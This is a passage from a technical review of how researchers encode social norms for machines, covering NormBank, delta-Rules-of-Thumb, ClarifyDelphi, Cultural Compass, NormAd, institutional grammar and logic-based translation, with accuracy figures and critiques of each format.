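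Reasoning with these rules could also require a lot of computation. Rintanen notes that each conflict between defaults can double the number of extensions, so *n* conflicts can produce as many as 2ⁿ. Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2008), in *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic*, cite a proof that checking whether a conclusion holds in at least one extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in a class that contains NP and is probably larger. A complete ranking of the rules makes the problem easier in two of the three logics that Rintanen studied, but specificity provides only a partial ranking, which does not make it easier in general.

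NormBank's records wouldn't need full default logic. No record's verdict serves as a condition of another, so a program could quickly find every record that matches a fully described situation and discard any whose constraints are a subset of another's. Most of the cost would come from paying people to write the exceptions.

### How often the records are right

Ziems and colleagues consider agreement between workers a poor measure for such a creative and subjective task. Instead, they had people evaluate finished records for 300 combinations of setting and behavior by answering four questions. The first two were about all the conditions together, and the other two were about individual constraints.

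| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Can all the conditions be true at once? | 82.5% |
| Do they make the norm label accurate? | 55.0% |
| Does the constraint help to express a human rule or expectation? | 72.9% |
| Is it relevant, without being redundant or true by definition? | 81.7% |

The 55% is low for data that other researchers may treat as correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in age, profession and worldview. For example, one worker marked honoring one's ancestors on Cambodian New Year as normal for Cambodians, while someone who didn't know the tradition marked it as unexpected.

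Differences in knowledge surely explain some of the errors, but not why the conditions couldn't all be true at once in more than a sixth of the situations. In one record, which may have counted as redundant, showing up late to a meeting is unexpected if the person's behavior is "come in late". Ziems and colleagues also write that NormBank's norms have answers that a majority can agree on, which is hard to reconcile with majorities finding only about half of the records fully correct.

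Errors matter more when a program combines records. If each record is correct 55% of the time and errors are independent, a program that draws a conclusion from three records will have three correct ones only about 17% of the time (0.55³).

The workers were English speakers living in the United States in 2022, and Ziems and colleagues have no data on how quickly the norms will go out of date. About 24% of the norms involve an identity attribute such as country, age, gender or religion. Some of these are doubtful, for example the norm that it is unexpected for a man to wear earrings in church. The fields make such norms easier to check than plain sentences would, because a researcher can retrieve every norm that mentions gender and ask the people concerned to review them.

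### Applying the five tests

NormBank passes the first of the five tests of whether norms can be combined as in logic, which is to join conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Every formula built from these words has an equivalent in its format of ANDs joined by OR. For instance, running the blender is rude at 5am or after midnight, unless the whole building is up for a party. This becomes

(5am ∧ ¬party) ∨ (after midnight ∧ ¬party)

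The format can be wordy, since a norm with ten independent either-or conditions would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, alternatives.

Negation works less well for behaviors than for conditions. Workers can't label "not tipping" directly, because negated behaviors are filtered out. A program can't safely infer its label from the label for tipping either, because "expected" may mean only that a behavior is likely, as in the example of the president, who breaks no norm by sleeping elsewhere.

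PERSON and OTHER are a simple form of variables, but the records don't specify whether OTHER means everyone else or just someone. In one record, smoking a cigar in a limousine is okay if OTHER is not a young child and is not bothered by smoke, and this must be true of every other passenger. In another, about a pregnant patient's blood test, OTHER is an obstetrician, and one is enough. In logic, the first condition is a "for all *y*" statement and the second is a "there is a *y*" statement. A program that read both as "there is" would allow smoking near a young child if another passenger was an adult who didn't mind smoke.

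The format can nest one norm inside another only as text. The limousine record also requires that the limousine's rules not be "forbids smoking". This condition contains a prohibition, but a program can't connect it with other prohibitions unless it can interpret the phrase.

Time of day, season and holidays have their own slots, but the order of events does not. "Apologize after you have woken someone" would need a constraint such as "PERSON's behavior is 'woke someone'", in which only the past tense shows that the waking came first. The behavior slot also holds simultaneous actions, such as wearing headphones while listening to music. Naming the stage of an event sometimes helps show the order, as with a patient who is still checking in at the dentist's.

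Conflicts have no field either, and specificity settles only some of them.

A program that derives a verdict for a new case from an old one first has to determine whether the old verdict still applies given the new details. Suppose a record labels drinking soda in a restaurant as okay when the person's role is "waiter". That verdict should carry over if a new case adds that the waiter has red hair, but not if it adds that the waiter is working. Each detail is one extra constraint, and the format doesn't indicate which one matters.

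## Free-text exceptions and fields for culture

Any fixed list of fields will miss some circumstance that matters, so some researchers describe the circumstance in plain language and label only its effect on the judgment. Others add more fields, mainly to record whose norm it is and what kind of interaction it governs.

### Labeling only the effect of a context

*What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adds 578,000 contexts to 115,000 actions from Social Chemistry 101, about five per action. Each record in its dataset, delta-Rules-of-Thumb, contains an action with its original judgment, a context, a label for the context's effect, and a reason.

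| Action and judgment | Context | Effect on the action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a fire: it's dangerous | in a field of dry grass | less acceptable | the fire is likely to get out of control |
| Letting your mom borrow your car: it's nice | she is under the influence of drugs or alcohol | less acceptable | she could endanger other people |
| Flaking out on someone: it's rude | the person has been harming themselves or someone else | more acceptable | it protects you |
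| Not wanting to be friends with my ex: it's ok | we have kids together | less acceptable | raising the kids together gets harder |

The label is relative because it compares the action in this context with the same action without the added context. Lending your car to a drunk mother is less acceptable than lending it to her in general, but the label doesn't show whether it is wrong. Rao and colleagues avoid absolute verdicts to leave room for different perspectives. A program that needs a yes or no therefore can't get one from this label, whereas NormBank's labels are verdicts.

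Language models wrote the contexts. Rao and colleagues started with GPT-3 and then had a much smaller model learn from its own best output:

1. Generate. GPT-3 wrote 212,000 contexts, with reasons, for 60,000 actions.
2. Filter. Crowdworkers rated 20,000 machine-written contexts, and the researchers trained a second model, the critic, to predict such ratings. Only 85,000 of GPT-3's contexts passed.
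3. Retrain. The researchers trained Flan-T5, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the contexts that passed. This student model then wrote ten contexts in each direction for new actions, and the cycle started again.

From the second round on, the filter also removed redundant contexts. Another model estimated whether one context implied another, and if each implied the other, the filter kept only one. After two rounds of training on its own output, the student model generated contexts for 94,000 actions. The researchers applied a stricter critic threshold to these contexts and added those that passed to the earlier material.

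People who checked a sample of 1,000 accepted 85.9% of the contexts and 98.5% of the reasons. These rates are not directly comparable with the 55% for NormBank's labels, because it is easier to say whether dry grass makes a fire more or less acceptable than to say whether a full set of conditions makes a verdict correct. Even on the easier question, all three annotators gave the same answer only 57% of the time.

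The critic also overrates the model it helped to train. It accepted 86% of the final student's first-choice contexts, while people accepted only 71%. The critic accepted 77% of those from GPT-4, which was then the strongest model in the comparison.

Some of the student's mistakes are trivial additions, such as staying up all night "while in a relationship". Others are far-fetched, such as a chess team made up of people convicted of serious crimes. Still others have the opposite of the intended effect. Asked for a context that makes offering people money less acceptable, the student chose a recipient in a vulnerable financial situation. Rao and colleagues count this as an error, but it would be correct if the money came with conditions, a deciding detail that the plain-English context leaves out.

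### Do fixed slots fragment the context?

Rao and colleagues object that NormBank forces contexts into concepts such as settings, roles and behaviors, "narrowing and fragmenting the scope of contextualization". They want to allow contexts like "when you're camping in a field of dry grass", in which several details interact. Camping makes a fire more acceptable, but dry grass makes it less so, and together they describe a bad place for a campfire.

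NormBank can express this example, though. A worker could write:

unexpected(set a fire) if setting = field ∧ behavior = camping ∧ ground = dry grass

Workers can type their own values, so the slots haven't narrowed the context. They also label the three constraints together, so the label reflects how the constraints interact. The formula no longer states that the camping happens on the grass, but any reader will assume it.

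The objection is stronger for contexts about relationships and knowledge. One context in delta-Rules-of-Thumb makes flaking out less acceptable if a close friend is going through a difficult time "and you know that they need your support". NormBank has slots for the friend's role and state, but what PERSON knows about OTHER would have to be typed into a slot as a clause. The shared children in the ex example are also hard to represent, because they are third parties and NormBank has only PERSON and OTHER.

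Free-text contexts often contain the same kinds of information as slots. When Rao and colleagues sorted 200 of their contexts by hand, the common types included the role of the person acting, the roles of others, the location, the timing and the objects involved. Most of these are close to NormBank's categories. The main addition was the relationship between several people.

A bigger advantage of delta-Rules-of-Thumb is that it gives reasons, which NormBank lacks. Someone who knows that a fire in dry grass is likely to get out of control can extend the norm to a pine forest in a drought. But this advantage doesn't depend on free-text contexts, since NormBank could have added a field for the reason and kept its slots.

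Free-text contexts are hard to search and compare because they don't share a vocabulary. A researcher can retrieve every NormBank record with "night" as the time of day, but a free-text context might contain "after dark", "at 2am" or "when everyone is asleep" instead. A program also can't tell which of two free-text contexts is more specific by comparing lists of constraints. A model that detects implication could partly replace this comparison, because "camping in a field of dry grass" implies "in a field of dry grass" but not the other way round. However, the model's answers are estimates, and Rao and colleagues used such a model only to remove duplicates.

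Free text doesn't solve the problem of combining norms either. As with the waiter's soda, the labels for a barbecue and for dry grass don't determine the verdict on a barbecue in dry grass.

### Asking for the detail that changes the verdict

NormBank's format doesn't indicate which new details would overturn a verdict. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) estimates which missing detail matters by generating a question about the situation. The system is trained to favor questions whose possible answers would lead to very different verdicts.

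Offering a cup of coffee to a colleague is nice, but offering one to a toddler is irresponsible, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a good question. "When did you offer it?" is a poor one because the answer hardly matters.

During training, a second model writes two hypothetical answers to each question, one that supports the usual judgment and one that undermines it. The system merges each answer with the situation and passes the result to Delphi, which gives probabilities for "bad", "OK" and "good". The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

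reward = ½ Σ w ln(w/m) + ½ Σ s ln(s/m)

Here *w* is the probability of a verdict after the undermining answer, *s* is its probability after the supporting answer, *m* is the average of the two, and the sums run over the three verdicts. The reward ranges from 0, when the answers make no difference, to about 0.69. The probabilities below are invented.

| Question | Answer | Bad | OK | Good | Reward |
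|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | a toddler | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| | a colleague | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | |
| When did you offer it? | late in the evening | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| | this morning | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | |

Before this stage, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the question generator on 33,000 questions, most of them written by crowdworkers. Five workers each wrote a question about a given situation, and they rarely wrote the same one. For "tipping people decently", their questions included whether the service was good and whether the tipper could afford it. A situation can therefore lack several important details at once.

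In a test on 500 situations, people could think of both a supporting and an undermining answer to 44% of the system's questions, compared with 37% for plain "why" questions. The improvement is modest, and "why" does surprisingly well given that it needs no special training objective. A variant that generated many questions and picked the one with the highest divergence changed Delphi's verdict more often than the trained system did (33% against 25%), but people could think of both kinds of answer to only 35% of its questions. Apparently, a question that sways Delphi won't always sway people.

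A clarification question works a bit like a field made for a single case. "Who did you offer it to?" elicits OTHER's role, but only where that role matters. But the method can't supply a missing norm. The question earns a reward only if Delphi's judgments already reflect the norm that toddlers shouldn't drink coffee.

The two datasets also define "strengthening" differently. In ClarifyDelphi, a strengthening answer supports the usual judgment, whatever it is, while in delta-Rules-of-Thumb, a strengthening context makes the action more acceptable. For a rude action such as flaking out, the same context can therefore be strengthening in one dataset and weakening in the other.

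### Six dimensions for cultural norms

Data can reflect a particular culture even when the schema has no field for culture. Rao and colleagues asked their final student model what would make "not having freedom of speech" in various countries less acceptable. Its first answer for the United States, Britain and Japan was "in a workplace setting". It gave different answers for countries including China, India and Russia, which the researchers take as a possible sign of Western bias. Nothing in a delta-Rules-of-Thumb record shows whose view it reflects.

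*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a norm along six dimensions, the first of which is culture. The last two columns show its labels for two norms.

| Dimension | Values | Sudan: arrive on time for gatherings | Canada: don't discuss wealth, relationships or politics uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural context | a country, a larger cultural sphere or a subculture | Sudan | Canada |
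| Situational context | general; situation-specific | situation-specific | situation-specific |
| Interactional context | human-human; human-AI | human-human | both |
| Domain of conduct | behavior; belief; language | behavior and belief | language |
| Mode of articulation | prescriptive; descriptive | prescriptive | both |
| Basis of adherence | formal, such as law; informal | informal | informal |

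The most useful of these is the interactional context, which separates human-human norms from human-AI norms. In Egypt, leaving a little food on your plate shows appreciation for the host, so a chatbot that advises a guest to finish everything violates a human-human norm. A chatbot that asks a Canadian about their wealth uninvited violates a human-AI norm. This separation improves on the Moral Integrity Corpus, whose alignment field put similar faults under one label.

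The basis of adherence records why people follow a norm, which could be formal pressure, such as law, or informal socialization. People may obey a law mainly because their neighbors would disapprove if they broke it. The legality field in Social Chemistry 101 can't show that reason. Cheng and colleagues left this dimension out of their test because it would require a legal assessment.

The situational context is too coarse to help much with combining norms. "Situation-specific" marks a norm as conditional, but the condition itself stays in the sentence, as in Social Chemistry 101. NormBank's slots record far more detail about the situation.

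Some of the labels are also puzzling. Under a norm from Chile, arriving slightly late is acceptable at social gatherings but not at business meetings. Cheng and colleagues label this norm as general, although it gives different rules for two situations. They intend the descriptive label to follow from a norm's wording, but they apply it to a norm from Singapore that begins "One must always". The researchers refined the categories by annotating norms themselves and discussing their disagreements, but they report no agreement figures.

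As a demonstration, they generated 40 prompts per norm, crossing four kinds of request with five kinds of scenario and naming the country in half of them. One language model then identified the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judged whether the chatbot's reply violated them. The table shows the violation rates.

| Model | Human-human, no country named | Human-human, country named | Human-AI, no country named | Human-AI, country named |
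|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country gave a clear improvement only for Gemini, and only on human-human norms. All three models violated fewer norms from Western countries, such as the United States and Sweden, than from China and South Korea.

These rates don't show how often chatbots cause offense in ordinary use, because some prompts were written to invite a violation. Each figure comes from a single run in May and June 2025, on models now out of date. Cheng and colleagues leave checking the automated judgments against human experts to future work. The human-AI columns are especially uncertain because the norms come from a collection of etiquette between people.

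### Categories of conversation and machine drafts

Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VIDEONORMS*, classify norms by what people are doing in a conversation. They took 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows. Their eleven categories are thanks, apology, admiration, greeting, farewell, requesting information, granting a request, rejecting a request, criticism, agreement and disagreement. Anything else goes in a custom category. The list builds on a taxonomy from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets.

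A record also describes the setting and the social hierarchy, names the person the norm applies to, states the norm in a sentence, and marks whether the person follows it. It gives verbal and nonverbal evidence for that judgment, such as a quoted line or a facial expression. In the Moral Integrity Corpus, by contrast, workers recorded that a reply broke a rule but not how they could tell.

In a pilot, annotators who wrote norms from scratch disagreed a lot, because even a short clip can illustrate many norms. The work was also slow, expensive and tiring. Varimalla and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.0 Pro draft every record, and three annotators who had grown up in the relevant culture corrected each draft.

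The annotators changed 18–26% of the fields for the American shows, depending on the show, and 42–53% for the Chinese ones. The researchers conclude that fully automatic extraction is risky, especially for cultures with little training data. But part of the gap may come from the annotators. All three agreed on 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones, and on 41% of the Chinese items each gave a different answer. If people from the same culture disagree that much, some of their edits probably reflect differences of opinion, not mistakes by Gemini.

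Having annotators correct drafts also limits coverage. Varimalla and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for correct norms, not a complete list of the norms in each clip. Annotators have little reason to add a norm that Gemini missed. They may also accept a mediocre draft when they would have written a better one themselves.

### Can a country name replace the rule?

Fields such as "Egypt" or "respect for the host" are short and easy to search, but how useful they are depends on how much of the full rule a reader can recover from them. *NormAd* (Abhinav Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested this on language models. Kavel Rao, of delta-Rules-of-Thumb, is a different researcher.

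They had GPT-4 turn etiquette norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, into 2,633 short stories covering 75 countries. In one story, Sarah eats with her left hand. The model has to answer whether this is socially acceptable, with "yes", "no" or "neither", and it gets one of three contexts:

- Country: India
- Value and country: hygiene in dining, India
- Rule of thumb: avoid eating with your left hand

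Two years later, Singh, Pathak and colleagues repeated the test with newer models on a corrected version of the stories (*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, 2026). The table compares both sets of results.

| Who answered | Rule of thumb | Value and country | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6% | 91.6% | not tested |
| Best models in 2024 | 87.6% | up to 63% | up to 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.5% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
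| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.8% | 71.5% | 65.3% |

GPT-4 scored the 87.6%, but it may have had an advantage because it wrote the stories. The next best model scored 81.8%. The human figure for value and country is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from only 12 stories for each of three countries.

Singh and colleagues show that coarse labels seem a poor replacement for the sentence, even after two years of progress, mostly because of the "neither" stories. Abhinav Rao and colleagues created these by pairing a story with an unrelated rule from a different cultural region. In one, a guest greets the host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly. "Neither" is correct because the rule doesn't apply, but a model given only "Peru" can't infer that the missing rule was about clothes.

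The next table separates these stories from the rest. The figures for stories where the rule applies combine Singh and colleagues' results for "yes" and "no" stories.

| Model | Stories | Rule of thumb | Value and country | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | rule applies | 97% | 96% | 94% |
| | rule doesn't apply | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | rule applies | 97% | 86% | 80% |
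| | rule doesn't apply | 72% | 10% | 1% |

Where the rule applies, Gemini does almost as well with only the country name as with the full rule. Luna's performance drops more, and nearly all of the drop is on violations. With only the country name, it recognizes 97% of the acceptable acts but 62% of the unacceptable ones.

Singh and colleagues didn't test the models without any context, so the country label may not account for all of Gemini's 94%. Some stories may be easy to judge without it. In the original study, the country label didn't help the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had an F1 of 0.48 with no context and 0.47 with the country.

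Singh and colleagues also asked separately whether a norm applied to a story and whether the action conformed to it. They scored the answers with Youden's J, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance. On whether the norm applied, Gemini scored 0.81 when given the rule, 0.51 when given the value and country, and 0.15 when given the country alone. On conformity, its score fell only from 0.97 with the rule to 0.88 with the country alone.

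A country field can help a capable model recall a norm, but it can't identify which norm the record is about. A value field is more informative because it gives the topic. A careful reader could tell from "neat appearance" that the norm has little to do with thanking a host. Neither field can replace the free-text sentence when a program has to decide whether a record applies to a new case.

Adding fields also multiplies the number of cases. *Whose Norms?* (2026) extends the NormAd stories with the age and gender of the person acting and the person receiving the action, and whether their countries are the same, close or far apart. With two values for each age and gender, each story has 48 versions, so the 2,633 stories become 126,384. If the verdict can differ between versions, a dataset of human judgments would need a separate answer for each.

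Models may also fail to apply norms they know. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark that builds its questions from individual norms, finds a gap between models' knowledge of cultural norms and their ability to reason with them. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), prompting a model to ask and answer its own questions first, much as in ClarifyDelphi, raised accuracy on NormAd's "yes" and "no" stories slightly, from 70.5% to 72.1%.

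Writing out the relevant norm may help more. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer the norms that apply to a question and state them as sentences, which a smaller model then reads before answering. On SafeWorld, a set of questions about cultural norms, the share of answers containing at least one expected norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%.

Most of that gain didn't depend on the special training, since the same norm-writing model reached 72.7% without it. The norm writer is also about twice the size of the model that answers, so some of the benefit may come from its greater knowledge rather than the sentence format. On another benchmark, CultureBank, the score rose only from 81.3% to 81.6%. The measure also favors the method, because a model that has just read a norm is likely to mention it.

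## Institutional grammar and translation into logic

"Don't run the blender at 5am unless the neighbors are away" contains a prohibition, a time and an exception. People recognize these easily, but a program needs someone to mark which words play which part. Political scientists have marked up rules by hand since the 1990s, mostly in laws and regulations. Computer scientists have tried to translate sentences into logical formulas automatically, first with parsers and then with language models.

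### Crawford and Ostrom's grammar

In 1995 the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a grammar of institutions. By institutions they meant the shared rules, norms and strategies that guide behavior, not organizations such as schools. Watkins and Westphal (2015), in *People Don’t Talk in Institutional Statements*, explain its five parts with one of Ostrom's examples, a rule about livestock:

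| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | who the statement is about | all villagers |
| Deontic | may, must, should or their negations | must not |
| Aim | the action or outcome | let their animals trample |
| Conditions | when or where it applies | the irrigation channels |
| Or else | the sanction | the owner of the animals pays a fine |

A statement with all five parts is a rule. A norm lacks the "or else" part. For example, an office may have a norm that people who use the microwave must clean up their mess. A strategy lacks both the "or else" and the deontic, as in the habit that whoever placed a phone call calls back if the line drops. "Norm" is a narrower term in institutional grammar than in the datasets, where it also covers illegal acts.

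The grammar has a component for sanctions, which Social Chemistry 101, the Moral Integrity Corpus and NormBank all lack. Unlike Social Chemistry 101, it also treats conditions as a separate component from the start.

### A blender rule in Institutional Grammar 2.0

*Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2022) revised the scheme. It includes the object of the action, which Siddiki and others had added in 2011. It divides conditions into activation conditions, which determine when a statement applies, and execution constraints, which limit how someone carries out the action. It also covers statements that define something, such as what counts as a traffic light, instead of regulating it.

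Coders can choose among three levels of detail. IG Core can leave a condition in one piece. IG Extended breaks it into smaller statements with parts of their own, and IG Logico adds labels for meaning, such as labeling an officer's role as enforcer.

Frantz (2025), in *IG Parser*, presents a notation in which the coder wraps each part of the original sentence in brackets. Take an invented house rule: "Tenants must not run a blender before 7am unless the neighbors are away, or else the neighbors may complain to the landlord." At the second level, a coder could write:

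A(Tenants) D(must not) I(run) Bdir(a blender) Cac(before 7am) Cac{when A(the neighbors) I(are) Cex(at home)}, O{or else A(the neighbors) D(may) I(complain) to Bind(the landlord)}

A, D, I and O stand for attributes, deontic, aim and "or else". Bdir and Bind are direct and indirect objects, Cac is an activation condition, and Cex is an execution constraint. Round brackets hold plain text, and curly brackets hold a smaller statement.

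The coder has already had to interpret the sentence, changing "unless the neighbors are away" to "when the neighbors are at home", which leaves open what happens if only one of them is at home.

Coders can join statements with AND, OR, XOR (one or the other but not both) and NOT. They can also chain sanctions with "or else", where each sanction applies only if somebody has violated the statement before it. In one of Frantz and Siddiki's examples, organic farmers must comply with the regulations, or else the certifier must revoke their certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation.

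This lets the grammar distinguish an exception from a violation, which NormBank's constraints can't do. The neighbors' absence belongs in an activation condition, so a tenant who makes a smoothie while they are away hasn't broken the rule. A duty to wrap the blender in a towel arises only once the tenant has broken the rule, so it could go under "or else", though this stretches the component a little because Frantz and Siddiki describe it as a sanction.

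The grammar can also represent one norm inside another. "If you may use the kitchen, you must clean it" becomes an activation condition with its own "may", followed by a statement with "must". The grammar represents variables less well. The house rule mentions the neighbors twice, and no component marks them as the same people or as the neighbors of that particular tenant, though a coder could invent a label for this. The grammar also has no component for ranking two conflicting statements.

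Frantz's software checks the brackets, splits combined statements into single ones and exports them as tables or tree diagrams. It doesn't derive verdicts, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular tenant has broken the rule has to supply the facts and the reasoning.

The operators need care too. Frantz and Siddiki treat "Organic farmers must [NOT] sell their produce under the organic farming label" as equivalent to putting NOT in front of the whole statement that they must sell it. In deontic logic these are different:

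O¬s: they are obliged not to sell

¬Os: they are not obliged to sell

"Must not" bans an action, while "need not" leaves people free to do it or not. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* includes this distinction among its test items. If you are not required to attend a meeting, you may stay away, but it doesn't follow that you must. A program that followed the institutional grammar codebook literally could turn "you don't have to bring a gift" into "you must not bring a gift". The grammar's operators resemble those of logic, but whoever writes the program determines what they mean.

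### Coding norms that nobody has written down

Frantz intends the grammar for informal social norms as well as laws. Laws contain sentences about who must do what. When Watkins and Westphal studied how ten groups around Chicago decide how to restore oak woodlands, they had no such sentences and worked from 80 interviews and notes from more than 50 meetings and workdays.

The researchers first tried the usual method of selecting passages and labelling them. This failed because interviewees told anecdotes about how things get done, and the parts of a single statement could be scattered across several interviews. So they wrote the statements themselves and inferred the missing parts.

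One norm Watkins and Westphal identify is that ecologists should take restoration questions to Sue because she is experienced. Their evidence is remarks by three people. One feels fortunate that the staff have been there so long, another recalls that Sue always asks whether everyone is comfortable with a planned burn, and Sue says she accepts responsibility if there is a problem. Nobody says in these remarks that ecologists should go to Sue. Watkins and Westphal inferred the "should" from her colleagues' esteem for her, which they count as an emotional reward for following the norm.

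This is a reasonable reading, but another coder could easily have found a different norm or none. On a first batch of interviews, the two researchers agreed on 80% of the statements, which they consider very strong agreement. However, the figure is not corrected for chance, and the other 20% were statements that only one of them had extracted.

The final list has about 1,700 statements. Well over half are strategies, and norms are the smallest group. These proportions partly reflect the coding method, because the researchers counted a statement as a norm only if somebody had expressed emotion about following or breaking it and no tangible sanction applied. Earlier researchers who applied the grammar to two American laws found mostly norms, because they recorded a sanction only where the text stated one. Whether a statement is coded as a rule, a norm or a strategy therefore depends heavily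 on how much the coder infers.

Conditions were the weakest part. In the interviews they tended to be the default, "at all times and in all places", which would mean that ecologists should go to Sue even when she is on vacation. The grammar has a place for conditions, but someone still has to ask people about them. NormBank's workers, who were paid to think of conditions, supplied far more.

Other researchers have also found the work hard. *The Grammar of rules-in-use*, which offers a protocol for unwritten rules, describes applying the grammar to interviews as "far from straightforward". According to Frantz, most studies have stayed small because detailed coding takes so much effort. *Advancing Text Analysis for Nonprofit Research* introduces a classifier that automates the coding with strong accuracy, but the texts it codes are the laws and policies that govern nonprofits.

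Rules of thumb fall between laws and interviews, because a worker has already put the unwritten norm into a sentence. "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" still has no actor and no deontic. A coder would need to add "people" and "should not", and keep "rude" as a label. The judgment field in Social Chemistry suits this sentence better.

### From a rule of thumb to a proof

The system in *Neuro-symbolic Commonsense Social Reasoning* (Chanin and Hunter, 2023) works without a human coder. It takes a rule of thumb and a situation from Social Chemistry 101, translates both into first-order logic, and tries to prove that the rule applies. It handles "It's rude to hang up on someone" as follows.

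1. Draw a graph. A parser converts the sentence into an Abstract Meaning Representation, which is a graph of concepts and the roles that connect them. "Rude" points to "hang up", which points to "someone". The graph leaves out tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural, so sentences with different wording can have the same graph.

2. Write a formula. An existing algorithm translates the graph into

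   ∃R (rude(R) ∧ ∃H (ARG1(R, H) ∧ hang-up(H) ∧ ∃S (ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S))))

   ARG1 and ARG2 are roles from the graph. The formula means only that at some point a rude hanging-up took place.

3. Make it a rule. Chanin and Hunter know that a rule of thumb judges an action, so they drop the "there is" signs and turn the judgment into a consequence:

   hang-up(H) ∧ ARG2(H, S) ∧ someone(S) → rude(H)

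   Now it covers every case of hanging up on someone.

4. Simplify the verdict. The system replaces rude(H) with BAD(H). Every rule ends in GOOD, ¬GOOD, BAD or ¬BAD.

5. Translate the situation. "Hanging up on my cousin" becomes a set of facts about a particular event *h* and a particular person *p*: hanging(*h*), ARG2(*h*, *p*), person(*p*), and a few more that make *p* the narrator's cousin.

6. Look for a proof. The system tries the four verdicts one by one. To prove BAD(*h*), it substitutes *h* for H and *p* for S.

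An ordinary theorem prover would fail at the last step because "hang-up" and "hanging" are different symbols, as are "someone" and "person". Chanin and Hunter compare word embeddings instead. These are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The comparison is

similarity = ½ (cos θ + 1)

where θ is the angle between two embeddings. Two symbols match if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which works well at around 0.9. A proof is only as good as its weakest match. If the two pairs scored 0.97 and 0.93 (invented figures), the proof would score 0.93, and the system would conclude that hanging up on the cousin is bad.

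The graphs must also have the same shape to match, and often they don't. A rule about being nice to dogs wouldn't match a situation with a white dog, because "white" adds a node. The system therefore also tries merging neighboring nodes and averaging their embeddings, so that "white dog" becomes a single node similar to "dog".

The result is a proof that a person can inspect. Anyone who dislikes the verdict can see which rule and matches produced it and can edit or delete the rule, neither of which the original Delphi allowed.

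The translation into logic discards most of what the sentence said about the judgment. "Rude" and "wrong" both become BAD. The rule that you should always give people birthday gifts becomes GOOD, and so, presumably, does a rule that only calls an act nice. The formulas have no operator for obligation or permission, so they lose the same distinction that Social Chemistry's "expected/OK" blurs. They also omit Social Chemistry's fields for moral foundation, agreement, legality and cultural pressure. The parser even has to separate the judgment from the action, although workers had already done this by hand.

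### Matching 10,000 rules to situations

Chanin and Hunter drew 10,000 rules at random, along with the situations for which workers had written them. The system should prove each rule's verdict for its own situation, but fail to do so when they replace the rule with a random one. For example, the rule against befriending an ex's family should apply to "being friends with my ex's sister", but a rule about birthday gifts should not.

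Raising the similarity threshold increased precision by excluding matches between rules and largely unrelated situations, but it lowered recall by also excluding correct matches that were worded differently.

The system missed most matches when the graphs allowed few node merges. Letting it merge up to six nodes raised recall considerably, with little effect on precision. For pairs in which more than about 80% of the graph could be merged, recall exceeded precision, which fell slightly when nearly everything could be merged.

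Chanin and Hunter take this as a reason to loosen the restrictions on merging. But merging removes logical structure, and the system worked best where it relied least on logic. If the system merges a whole action into one node, it compares two averaged embeddings, as an ordinary text similarity method would, and then attaches a verdict.

The restrictions exist for good reasons. One of them forbids merges that remove a negation, since merging the parts of "a man who is not small" would lose the "not". Another prevents the system from losing track of a person mentioned twice. These rules protect the meaning but leave many graphs with shapes that don't match. Opposites cause a further problem. A rule about gifts that aren't too big should cover a small gift, but the system doesn't know that what is small isn't big. Chanin and Hunter suggest adding a formula for this:

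big(X) → ¬small(X)

Someone would then need such formulas for every pair of opposites that matters.

The test also penalizes a system that handles negation correctly. One sample pair matches the rule that you're expected to buy Christmas presents for the kids in your life with the situation "not buying my roommate's kids Christmas presents this year". The rule approves of buying presents, and the narrator isn't buying any, so a correct prover should find no good act. The test would count that as a miss. The right conclusion is that the narrator has broken the rule. Social Chemistry has a field for whether a person performs the action, which would help in cases like this, but the system doesn't use it.

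The negative examples, however, are easy. A program could reject a rule about birthday gifts for a situation about an ex's sister by topic alone. Hanging up on a scammer would be much harder to handle. The graph fits the rule perfectly, so the system would call the act bad. Because its rules are strict implications, more information about the caller can't change that result.

The system also handles only one rule and one situation at a time, so it doesn't have to resolve conflicts between rules. If it combined conflicting rules, such as the two about asking a boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex, it would need defeasible rules or a ranking. Chanin and Hunter leave combining several rules with background knowledge to future work.

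### Language models as translators

Since then, researchers have used language models to write the formulas. Much of this work concerns laws, where the experts can at least consult an official text. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) translates part of Australia's telecommunications consumer code.

The logic they chose suits norms better than first-order logic. Its rules hold by default, it marks obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and a separate list records which rule wins in a conflict. The code's section on closing a complaint, for example, includes:

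complaint(X) ⇒ [O] ¬closeComplaint(X)

complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) ⇒ [P] closeComplaint(X)

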